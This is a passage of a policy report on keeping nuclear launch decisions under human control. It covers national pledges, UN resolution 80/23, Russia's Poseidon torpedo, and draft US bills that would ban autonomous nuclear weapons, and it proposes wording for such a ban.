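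Their best point is that a president might face the decision without ever having practiced it. They report that presidents do not take part in the nuclear command exercises that their officers attend. Peacetime rehearsals could fix this without an automatic mode, and a human approval law would permit them. Such a law would also permit the manual mode, though the president might then simply accept whatever the system displayed.

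### Decisions that humans make in advance

Pre-delegation authorizes subordinates to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances. Blair reports that American commanders had long held authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s through at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 he presumed they were still in effect. The conditions resemble Perimeter's, but a commander has to decide that they apply and that retaliation is right.

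Britain's letters of last resort are a harder case. A new prime minister writes one for each of the four missile submarines, and each crew locks its letter in a safe. Governments have kept the contents secret, but public accounts usually list four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgment, or put the submarine under an ally's command. Telling the captain to use their own judgment is a form of pre-delegation. If the letter orders retaliation, the prime minister may have made that decision years earlier, and the captain has to establish only that Britain's government no longer exists.

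A law that only required a person to have decided on nuclear use would allow all of these arrangements, as well as a machine that a president had armed in advance. Drafters need to ask who judges the facts at the time, and whether that person may decide not to launch, to tell them apart.

| Arrangement | What leaders decide in advance | Who judges the facts at the time | May that person hold fire? |
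|---|---|---|---|
| American pre-delegation | Who may retaliate, and in what circumstances | A senior commander | Yes |
| British letter leaving the choice to the captain | Who may decide | The captain | Yes |
| British letter ordering retaliation | To retaliate | The captain | Not under the letter |
| North Korea's clause, read as standing orders | The plan and the duty to strike | Officers | Apparently not |
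| Perimeter with a crew that assesses the situation | The conditions for a launch | The crew | Probably |
| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | The response to each kind of attack | A machine | No person judges |

A legislature could choose between two standards. The weaker would require a person to confirm, after the attack, that the conditions for a launch exist. It would rule out the automatic mode but allow everything else in the table, including North Korea's standing orders. The stronger would also require that the person be free not to launch. It would rule out North Korea's clause, and Britain would have to word its letters as permission to retaliate, not an order.

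The drawback of the stronger standard is that an enemy might attack in the hope that the captain would show mercy. That would be very risky, because a single submarine can destroy many cities and nobody outside the government knows what the letter says. The benefit is that the captain could hold fire after discovering that the silence from London had another cause, or if retaliation would kill millions more people and achieve nothing.

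Both standards could also encourage a government to give launch authority to more people, since it could no longer rely on a machine. Each additional officer with that authority might misread an attack or act without permission. Drafters could limit this risk by naming the posts that may hold the authority and letting officers use it only after a confirmed nuclear explosion on the country's territory and the loss of contact with everyone senior to them.

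## Government pledges of human control, 2022 to 2026

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted that humans should decide on nuclear use: the United States, Britain, France, China and India. None of them has signed a treaty to that effect, and only the United States has addressed this in a statute, the non-binding section 1638. The other commitments are speeches, summit statements and policy papers. Some cover the whole process from warning to launch, while others cover only the decision itself.

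### The three-power pledge of 2022

In June 2022, Britain promised in a policy on military AI to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. The following month, the United States, Britain and France issued a joint working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. In it, they promised "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon used much the same language in its Nuclear Posture Review that October.

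The three governments' commitment remains the broadest promise of human control any nuclear-armed state has made, since it covers warnings, advice and launch crews as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons. But, like the posture review, it does not specify which actions are critical, and "involvement" could mean as little as an officer watching a screen. The governments also described the commitment as consistent with long-standing policy, so they were not promising to change anything.

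A public promise of this kind can sometimes bind a state under international law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had publicly said the tests would end and had meant the promise to be binding. The 2022 paper would probably fail that test, since it reads as a description of good practice. Even if it passed, bringing a case would be difficult, because the United States and France do not accept the court's general jurisdiction, and Britain excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other recognized nuclear-weapon states have also accepted jurisdiction.

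The United States then tried to get other governments to make the same commitment. In February 2023 the State Department published a political declaration on military AI, a non-binding text for other governments to endorse. It included a sentence, in the same words as the 2022 paper, saying that states should keep human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. The department removed that sentence from the revised version it issued in November. It may have done so because it wanted many endorsements, and nearly all the governments whose support it sought had no nuclear weapons. Some of them may also have disliked a text that treated nuclear use as a legitimate "sovereign decision". The deletion did not change American policy, but governments that endorsed the final declaration made no promise about nuclear weapons.

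In September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action" that included the same sentence, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China attended but did not sign, and the organizers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Earlier that summer, White House official Tarun Chhabra had said that all countries should commit to keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions.

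In October 2024, the Biden administration also issued a framework on AI in national security that prohibited its agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Officials must obey such a directive, which makes it stronger than a pledge, but a president can rescind it without asking Congress.

### China and India accept a narrower principle

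On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording is the White House's, and BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that the official Chinese summary echoed it. China had refused this commitment, among others, when it declined to sign in Seoul two months earlier. The two governments had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, but are not thought to have discussed nuclear decisions there.

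The Lima wording covers only "the decision" to use nuclear weapons, so China could automate the assessment of warnings and the carrying out of orders without violating it. The leaders signed no agreement and set up no follow-up, and Biden had only two months left in office. Still, Beijing had long avoided direct official statements on the subject, and the meeting put its position on record in words that other governments can quote.

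India followed in October 2026. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, spoke for India in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee. He said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and endorsed the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as quoted in The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*.

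The word "should" makes this more a statement of belief than a pledge. In the same speech, Tewari offered to turn India's other nuclear commitments, including its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, into multilateral legal arrangements. He does not seem to have extended that offer to human control. Like China's statement, India's did not cover warning or execution.

### Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

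Russia has not publicly endorsed the American and Chinese position, according to VietTimes' *Ông Trump, ông Tập và ông Putin có thể cùng bàn cách*, which relays reporting by the Hong Kong newspaper *South China Morning Post*. Moscow takes part in general discussions of the risks of AI but resists commitments that might limit its military freedom of action. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use to the president, in a rule that does not mention machines.

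Pakistan does not appear to have made a national pledge. Its officials have criticized proposals on the subject for their scope and for overlooking differences between states, but have not argued that machines should decide on nuclear use. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and a promise about how it would decide to use them would amount to admitting it has them. North Korea has made no known pledge either, and its 2022 law instead orders "automatic" retaliation.

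### Resolution 80/23

Mexico and other states took the issue to the General Assembly in 2025, as NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported. On December 1 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which concerns AI in nuclear command and control. It has four operative paragraphs:

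1. The Assembly "demands" that humans keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command and communications systems, with or without AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines affirming that their systems will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should also say how they will apply this, and voluntarily inform other states as far as national security allows.
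3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session, at which India made its statement.

Despite the word "demands", the Assembly cannot bind states on such matters. The second paragraph would bring the most practical change because it calls on governments to explain how they carry out the principle, which none of the existing pledges does. It calls for policies and doctrines, not laws, so a government could satisfy it without going to its legislature.

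The vote was 118 in favor and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favor, though four had already promised some form of human control. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the First Committee had approved the text a few weeks earlier by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

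Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, set out the reasons that governments gave:

- Russia considered it premature to discuss the issue in the General Assembly before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command and control. China's reasoning was similar.
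- Pakistan argued that the resolution left out AI risks beyond command and control, and that it ignored differences in how states manage these systems and how much they disclose.

The complaint about benefits is accurate, since the preamble mentions useful applications of AI only for disarmament, such as verification, and lists several dangers for command systems. But a government can require human control of a technology without praising it, so the omission hardly explains a vote against the resolution. A better objection is that the 2022 pledge covers only actions "critical" to a nuclear decision, whereas the Assembly asked for human control and oversight of entire command systems. Someone who read that request strictly might object to software that reroutes a message around a jammed link before any operator notices.

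Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The American vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general supports this reading. The United States had backed a similar text in 2024 but opposed the 2025 resolution. According to Klare, it said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology.

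A compromise on the benefits of AI seems possible. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's UN mission, warned that fast AI could leave leaders less time to deliberate, but accepted that it could also help identify threats more accurately. A sentence acknowledging that benefit might win over a government whose only objection was the one it stated, but would not satisfy one that did not want the Assembly to set standards for nuclear forces at all.

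Somewhat oddly, the preamble credits the 2022 wording to France and Britain alone and names the United States only in connection with the Lima statement. The drafters may have seen no need to mention the United States twice, or the Trump administration may not have wanted the credit.

| State | Public commitment to human control | What it covers | Vote on 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper and posture review, 2022; statement with China, 2024 | Information, decision and execution | Against |
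| Britain | National policy and joint paper, 2022 | Information, decision and execution | Against |
| France | Joint paper, 2022 | Information, decision and execution | Against |
| China | Statement with the United States, 2024 | Decision | Abstained |
| India | Speech at the UN, 2026 | Decision | Abstained |
| Pakistan | No national pledge known | | Abstained |
| Russia | None known | | Against |
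| Israel | None known | | Against |
| North Korea | None known | | Against |

### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's review conferences adopt their conclusions by consensus, so a single government can block them. The 2026 conference in New York ended in May without agreement, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. While delegates were still meeting, Asia Times wrote that they were heading for a third straight failure.

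An agreed document could have extended the 2022 promise to China and Russia, which take part in these conferences along with the three governments that made it. It would still have been a political commitment and covered only five of the nine nuclear-armed states, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026

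Around November 11, 2026, the *South China Morning Post* reported that China, Russia and the United States were discussing AI in nuclear forces, and that the subject might come up if their leaders met at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the following week. Its unnamed sources said the aim was an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear field, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026).

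VietTimes reported in more detail that working groups had discussed both AI in critical weapon systems and a joint statement against nuclear war. One source called AI in nuclear weapons a relatively safe topic that was hardly new, and said an agreement on it would be easy to reach. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also thought the summit might produce some agreement on human control. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, relaying the same report, added that Moscow was wary of formal restrictions on its command systems.

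Xi, Trump and Putin met on November 19 and issued a four-point declaration. The first three points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. They did not mention AI or human control.

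Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, traces the sentence on nuclear war to a 1984 speech by Ronald Reagan and a 1985 US-Soviet statement. All five recognized nuclear-weapon states had endorsed the sentence in January 2022. The promise of dialogue is newer but vague. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders gave no time frame, and that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

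None of the three governments appears to have explained why the AI commitment is missing. The most likely reason is Russia's caution, since China and the United States had both accepted the principle two years earlier and a joint text also needed Russia's consent. The United States may also have been less interested than the sources implied. Williams noted that Trump wanted some form of cooperation on "superintelligence" that would set him apart from Biden, and repeating Biden's formula would not have done that. The press report may have exaggerated how far the talks had gone, since it relied on anonymous officials describing an agenda still under negotiation.

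Human control could still come up in the promised dialogue. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, and Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. But Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, point out that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. China could discuss who decides on a launch without discussing the size of its arsenal, which may make this subject easier for Beijing than most others in arms control.

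### Laws on who may order nuclear use

The United States is the only state known to have considered a statute requiring a human to decide on nuclear use. The nearest British proposal came from a House of Lords committee, which in 2023 urged the government to seek an international ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The committee did not propose a British statute to the same effect.

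The lack of bills elsewhere is weak evidence of what these governments intend. The US Congress writes detailed rules for the armed forces every year, so its members can easily propose a nuclear clause as part of them. In Britain and France the executive manages nuclear forces with little legislation, and in China and North Korea the legislature does not act independently of the leadership.

Several states have legal rules about who may order a nuclear strike, which differ from laws requiring human approval. In France, a decree has the chief of the defense staff carry out the president's order. Pakistan's National Command Authority Act of 2010 puts nuclear weapons under a body of ministers and military chiefs chaired by the prime minister. North Korea's law gives the power to the president of State Affairs, an office held by Kim Jong Un. India published a similar rule in 2003 as a cabinet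 decision, not a statute, giving sole authority to a political council under the prime minister.

These rules prevent a general or a minister from claiming the president's power. Their drafters were probably not thinking about computers, but the rules also offer some protection against machines. If software generated a launch order by itself, French officers could refuse it because the president had not given it.

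That protection fails if the authorized person chooses to automate, because a leader who armed an automatic system could claim to have given the order in advance. Pakistan's authority could approve such a system by the same collective procedure it uses for other decisions, and the act would help to legitimize it. Naming the person who gives the order also does not require that humans carry it out.

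A law requiring only that "a human" decide has the opposite weakness, because a colonel who launched without permission would comply with it, though he would break other rules. A legislature can avoid both problems by requiring a named person, or a named successor, to decide based on the circumstances at the time.

### Pledge and statute compared

Leaders can make a pledge faster than a legislature can pass a law. Biden and Xi agreed on their sentence in one meeting, though Washington had been pressing Beijing on nuclear matters for months. India's delegate made a pledge in two sentences of a speech. Members of Congress, by contrast, introduced their first bill in April 2023, and Congress had still not passed a ban by early December 2026. But a joint pledge is quick only if every party is willing, whereas a legislature does not need a rival's consent. The Shenzhen talks lasted weeks and produced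 no commitment on AI.

The sentence on nuclear weapons in the American political declaration lasted nine months. Other pledges have lasted longer, but mostly because no one has had a reason to break them. A statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it. In the United States, that requires winning a vote in both chambers, and usually overcoming a Senate filibuster, while opponents object in public.

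A law requiring human approval for nuclear use adds most to a pledge where someone independent of the executive must agree to repeal it. A British government with a large majority could repeal such a law within weeks. France sets out who gives the order to use nuclear weapons in a decree, which the government can amend without a vote in parliament. Russia's president sets nuclear doctrine himself, and in North Korea the ruler who wanted the country's nuclear law can have it rewritten.

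A joint pledge gets its strength from how the other party could respond if the pledge were broken. If the United States abandoned the Lima statement, which it made with China, Beijing could use this against it or treat its own promise as void. Repeating a pledge can also make it harder to drop. China's change of position between September and November 2024 fits the idea that diplomatic pressure works, although Beijing may have had other reasons to want a successful summit.

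Pledges and statutes are both public, and a pledge is easier to read, but it is also easier to drop without anyone noticing. Readers of the November 2023 declaration had to compare it with the earlier version to discover that the nuclear sentence was gone. Repealing a statute requires a bill, a vote and a record of who voted for it. A statute can also require officials to report on their compliance, though reports on nuclear matters would probably be classified and go only to a few committees.

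Pledges also tend to cover more than legislation, as the 2022 promise does compared with the American bills. Broad wording is easier to adopt when no lawyer has to apply it. If the same words were in a statute, the Pentagon would have to work out whether a satellite that automatically recognizes a missile's exhaust is performing a critical action, and what an officer must do to be involved in it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) similarly calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have agreed on no definitions or accountability mechanisms.

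The association wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and to hold technical talks on automated barriers against AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A single government could start with a narrow law that no machine may make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a broader policy on warning and execution with concrete examples of what its officers must do themselves. The policy would largely meet the request in resolution 80/23, but officials could cite it as proof that the law is unnecessary, as critics could with the 2023 bill.

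## Poseidon and the scope of a ban on research

Before a legislature can ban research and development of autonomous nuclear weapons, it has to define them. The hardest existing weapon to classify is Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. News reports routinely call it autonomous, though a person may have to order every attack.

### What Russia has built

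Soviet scientists considered a giant nuclear torpedo in the 1950s. Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic* reports that they dropped the project because they could not fit a reactor into it, which limited its range to 30 kilometers. Russia returned to the plans in the early 2000s, fearing that American missile defenses would stop its missiles. President Vladimir Putin announced the modern version, Poseidon, in 2018. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, describes it as a second-strike weapon meant to cross an ocean and hit coastal targets after the first exchange of warheads in a nuclear war.

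Even Poseidon's basic performance is uncertain. Nilsen gives a reported range of 10,000 kilometers and a maximum depth of 1,000 meters. 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese article drawing on the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, puts the top speed at 110 to 130 kilometers an hour, while El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* puts it at up to 185.

On October 29, 2025, Putin announced that Russia had successfully tested Poseidon the day before. He said that, for the first time, a submarine had launched the weapon with a booster engine and its reactor had then run "for a certain period of time". If true, this shows that the reactor can start at sea, but not that the weapon can cross an ocean. Reuters, carried in Cyprus Mail's *Russia tests nuclear capable Poseidon super torpedo Putin says* (2025), noted that there were "few confirmed details"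 about Poseidon. The War Zone's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) described the announcement as part of a wider pattern of Russian signaling, since it came days after news of a nuclear-powered cruise missile test.

According to Russian military blogs cited by Nilsen, the submarine *Khabarovsk* first went to sea on August 17, 2026, six years after it was due to enter service. It can reportedly carry six Poseidons but still has to finish its trials. Putin said this year that work on Poseidon was in its final stage, according to ТВ Центр's *Путин сообщил о завершающей стадии работ над "Буревестником" и "Посейдоном"* (2026). The experts quoted by 凤凰网 expect the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030.

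Western analysts think Russia probably exaggerates what Poseidon can do, according to Noviny.sk's *Rusko testuje ponorku Chabarovsk. Na palube má niesť šesť jadrových torpéd* (2026). One doubt is whether it is stealthy, because a torpedo that makes too much noise at high speed would be easy for NATO's sonar to find. William Alberque, a former NATO and US arms control official, sees Poseidon as a weapon of retaliation that in practice serves to put psychological pressure on the West.

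### How autonomous it is

In most of these reports, "autonomous" means only that the weapon travels without a crew. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert quoted by 凤凰网, gave the strongest hint of greater autonomy when he said that Poseidon could wait in one place in the ocean and set off as soon as it received a signal. Alberque, in Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, also thinks it could in theory stay at sea for a long time.

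If a commander sends the signal, a human still decides. If the weapon could also attack because signals had stopped arriving, it would be an underwater version of the automatic mode that Soviet leaders rejected for Perimeter. Neither expert suggests that Russia plans this.

A human order to launch Poseidon would also be unusually hard to take back. A 10,000-kilometer journey at 110 to 130 kilometers an hour would take three to four days. Commanders cannot recall a ballistic missile either, but it lands within about half an hour. During Poseidon's journey, governments could agree on a ceasefire or discover that the attack they were retaliating for had not happened. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so a Poseidon running deep probably could not receive an order to stop unless it came up or trailed an antenna near the surface. Russia does not seem to have disclosed whether Poseidon can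 receive such an order.

### Three definitions of an autonomous nuclear weapon

A research ban could define its subject as weapons that start an attack themselves, weapons that choose their targets themselves, or any uncrewed vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon. The table applies each definition to four kinds of weapon, listing Poseidon once for each of the two ways Russia might use it.

| Weapon | Starts an attack itself | Chooses its target itself | Uncrewed nuclear carrier |
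|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon, sent to a chosen city | No | No | Yes |
| Poseidon, waiting at sea | Only if it can attack without a signal from a person | Only if it picks its own city or ships | Yes |
| Ballistic missile | No | No, because people set the target before launch | Yes |
| Nuclear cruise missile | No | No, unless it searches for something to hit | Yes |
| Bomber able to fly without a crew | No, if a person orders the strike | Only if it hunts for targets, such as mobile launchers | Yes, and perhaps even with a crew aboard |

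The definition based on starting an attack covers the worst danger, a nuclear war that no person chose, without restricting existing American weapons. But it must apply to launch systems as well as weapons, because in an automatic retaliation system a computer in a command post starts the attack, and the missile it fires may be an ordinary one.

The 2023 bill borrowed its test, whether a system chooses a target, from the Pentagon, so military lawyers already know how to apply it. The test might not cover an automatic retaliation system with preselected targets, but it would cover some versions of Poseidon that the first definition does not. Boltenkov said the weapon could also strike groups of enemy ships. Because ships move, the weapon might have to find them again by itself after a journey of several days.

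U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, addresses how precisely a person must specify a target. It allows a person to select a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, but not a general class of targets or a model of tank. Under that rule, an officer could send a Poseidon to attack one identified carrier group, but not to attack whatever aircraft carrier it found first.

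A ban on all uncrewed carriers would be the easiest to apply and the least likely to pass, because every ballistic and cruise missile is uncrewed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026), the Senate committee's draft would authorize $3.9 billion for the Trident II submarine missile, $1.5 billion for a new air-launched cruise missile and $250 million for a naval one. Such a ban would put all $5.65 billion at risk. It might also affect the $6.1 billion for the B-21 bomber, which the Air Force has said could accommodate flight without a crew. The U.S. Senate table of contents for the same draft lists a section that would prohibit reductions in land-based missiles, so the committee is unlikely to accept a ban that would abolish them.

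A narrower ban could cover uncrewed vehicles that leave their base or crewed carrier with a nuclear weapon before anyone has ordered the weapon's use. It would exclude missiles, which are launched only on an order to attack, but include a Poseidon waiting on the seabed or an uncrewed bomber circling on alert. Either could cause a disaster through a software fault or a false signal, with nobody aboard to notice the error. A state with vulnerable forces might object that such patrols would help it survive a first strike, but crewed submarines can do the same.

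### From research to deployment

In research, scientists find out whether something could work. In development, engineers design and build a particular system to meet a military requirement. They then test it, and the armed forces deploy it if it passes. For an automatic launch system, research might mean using a university computer to simulate an attack, development might mean building a console that can write launch orders, testing might mean connecting the console to an unarmed missile, and deployment might mean installing it in a command post.

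The Pentagon's budget already makes a similar division, separating basic research, applied research and advanced technology development from later categories for prototypes and complete systems. A funding ban could begin at prototypes, a boundary auditors already know. But engineers sometimes build experimental hardware under the earlier categories, so a ban that relied only on budget labels would be easy to evade.

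Research and development are harder to separate for software than for a weapon like Poseidon, which needed a reactor, a hull and a special submarine. Nilsen dates the start of construction of that submarine, the *Khabarovsk*, to July 2014, and Putin first claimed a test with Poseidon's reactor running eleven years later. A program that chooses when to launch could move from a simulation to a command post much faster if someone connected it to equipment able to issue valid orders. For software, a drafter would do better to ban that connection than to try to identify when research became development.

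### Research that serves other purposes

A ban on all research "related to" autonomous nuclear weapons would cover much work that has other uses or makes nuclear accidents less likely.

Navigation is the simplest example. A vehicle like Poseidon has to find its way for days without satellite signals, as do crewed submarines and underwater drones that survey the seabed. The mathematics is the same whatever the vehicle carries. A ban on navigation research would greatly hamper the Navy without preventing a machine from starting a war.

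Warning software that compares radar and satellite data could help officers recognize a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1980. The same software could start an attack if engineers connected it to a launch system. It would make no sense to forbid better warnings because someone might misuse them, so a ban should apply to the connection between the warning and the launch.

General AI models present a different problem because their developers do not build them for any single task. A model trained to write software and analyze documents could, with extra work, also assess an attack and draft a launch order. No developer could prove that a capable model was useless for this purpose. A ban could cover the extra work rather than the models themselves, for example by prohibiting training a model on launch procedures so that it can act on them.

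Research into how autonomous nuclear systems fail may most need an exemption from a ban. A broadly worded ban might have prevented Payne's war games with language models, because they were research into machines that choose nuclear strikes. It might also prevent tests of how tired officers respond to a machine's bad advice. Intelligence agencies also need to study rival systems. American engineers might have to build a working model of Poseidon's control software to work out how it would behave after losing contact with its commanders. A ban that stopped them would leave the United States less able to predict an accident or to warn Russia about one.

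### What the 2026 bills cover

None of the 2026 bills in the US Congress bans research into autonomous nuclear weapons as such. Several regulate development or testing, mostly in clauses about autonomous weapons in general.

U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* prohibits only "using" AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, so the Pentagon could build and test a system for that purpose. Slotkin's office argues in a summary that safeguards on AI should govern "development, testing, fielding", but the nuclear clause does not cover those stages.

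Slotkin's bill does use the words "formal development" in its rules on waivers for other autonomous weapons. The secretary of defense would have to notify Congress within five days of issuing a waiver for a system's formal development. This is slightly odd, because the limit being waived concerns the employment of lethal force, so developing a system would not require a waiver. The wording probably comes from the Pentagon's directive, which requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The bill refers to the directive as it stood on January 25, 2023. That date has become important because the Arms Control Association reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to rewrite the directive.

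Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes closest to a development ban. Its nuclear clause also covers only "use", but under a separate clause the Pentagon may not "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon system. That clause would stop the Pentagon from developing a nuclear torpedo that chose its own targets. The official summary, the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), understates the clause by describing it as a ban on "general deployment".

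However, the U.S. Senate print of Gillibrand's bill has a serious gap. The development ban exempts "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are defined as engaging only targets that an operator has selected but may control the "timing of when to fire". An automatic retaliation system aimed at preselected cities fits that definition. The nuclear clause would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch the system's weapons, but engineers might lawfully develop and store the system. A Poseidon aimed at a preselected city would also be semi-autonomous.

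Gillibrand's conditions for exempt weapons also have a drafting problem. The Pentagon could develop an exempt weapon only after the secretary certified that it had completed realistic developmental and operational testing, but engineers cannot test a weapon before developing it. Taken literally, the condition would block new homing missiles that the sponsors evidently meant to allow. Lawyers would probably apply each requirement at the stage where it makes sense, but the sponsors should have specified those stages.

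The bill also allows exceptions to the development ban. The secretary could ask Congress for permission to develop, procure or field a particular autonomous weapon, but would have to explain why weapons under human control could not do the job. Congress would have to pass a joint resolution before the Pentagon fielded the weapon. But the resolution the bill prescribes approves only "operational deployment", and the bill does not specify when development could begin. Under a strict reading, development could not start until Congress had voted. The Pentagon would presumably argue that Congress cannot sensibly judge a weapon that does not yet exist.

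Schiff's bill regulates the whole process but bans less of it. Its requirements apply whenever the Pentagon "designs, tests, develops, procures, deploys, or uses" a covered weapon. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to verify that the design would let a commander control the use of force and that the weapon would stop if it could not complete an attack within set limits of time and area. Another clause would prevent an uncrewed weapon that lost communications from attacking targets no authorized person had selected, though that clause alone would still allow a Poseidon to continue to its assigned city.

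MeriTalk reports that Schiff's bill would also codify existing Pentagon limits on removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft would require rules on testing and human oversight before "prototyping, formal development, or fielding" of AI in weapons, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. But the draft's nuclear ban covers only use.

### The case for banning early

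An early ban could stop a weapons program before people have a stake in keeping it. Russia's Poseidon program now has a design bureau, a shipyard, one finished submarine and another under construction, and a dedicated facility being built for the Pacific Fleet. Slovenske novice reports plans for 30 of the weapons. Many people would lose work or prestige if Russia canceled the program, and it has continued despite years of delay. The United States has no such program, so Congress could ban one today without closing any factories.

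An early ban would also leave a president with no system to switch on in a crisis, whereas a president could ignore a law against use. How much a ban protects depends on how long the system would take to build. A ban could put deployment of a vehicle like Poseidon many years away. A crude launch computer that follows three or four rules might take months to build, since Soviet engineers could work on such systems with 1980s electronics. A country that banned these computers would therefore give up little, because it could build one fairly quickly if it later decided it had to.

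### The case against

Opponents of an early ban can argue first that engineers who have never worked on automatic launch may fail to recognize a rival's system or see how it could go wrong. This is a strong objection to banning simulations and studies. It is much weaker against a ban on building a working launch system, because most of the useful knowledge about how such a system fails comes from models that are not connected to a weapon.

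If the limits of a research ban are vague, cautious contractors might refuse to work on navigation or warning software, while a determined program office could argue that its launch computer was only a planning aid. Definitions based on purpose make this worse, because officials can always state a different purpose. It is easier to establish whether a program can send a valid launch order than to establish its purpose.

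A government could also hide forbidden work in a classified budget under another name, such as "resilient communications". Congress could reduce this risk by giving cleared inspectors access to launch equipment and by protecting engineers who report violations. Schiff's bill already includes protections for people who report misuse of AI. Some cheating would still be possible, but hidden work is harder to expand, test with real missiles and hand over to the forces that would operate it. The bans on biological weapons and low-yield warheads faced similar problems of definition and concealment.

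### A workable clause

These difficulties favor a ban that leaves research largely free and begins when someone builds a system capable of launching a weapon. A legislature could provide that no public money may pay to develop, build, test or deploy:

1. a system that can issue or carry out an order to use a nuclear weapon unless an authorized person decides, in the circumstances at the time, to use it;
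2. a nuclear weapon that can attack a target no authorized person has selected; or
3. an uncrewed vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon away from its base or crewed carrier before an authorized person has ordered its use.

The ban should apply to the whole government. Gillibrand's, Slotkin's and Schiff's bills concern the Department of Defense, but the National Nuclear Security Administration, which designs American warheads, is part of the Department of Energy. "Develop" should be defined to include connecting existing software to launch equipment, so that nobody could avoid the ban by buying a general-purpose AI model instead of building a new one.

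Five exemptions would protect legitimate work:

- Guidance and fuzes that carry out a human order against a target a person has selected. This keeps existing missiles legal.
- Software for warning, planning and communications, as long as it cannot produce a valid launch order by itself.
- Navigation research and general AI models that nobody has adapted for a forbidden system.
- Simulations, studies of failure and copies of foreign systems, if they have no connection to real weapons, launch equipment or codes. The government would report this work to the relevant committees each year.
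- Safety devices that can only prevent or cancel a launch. A machine that wrongly blocks a launch may weaken deterrence, but it cannot start a nuclear war.

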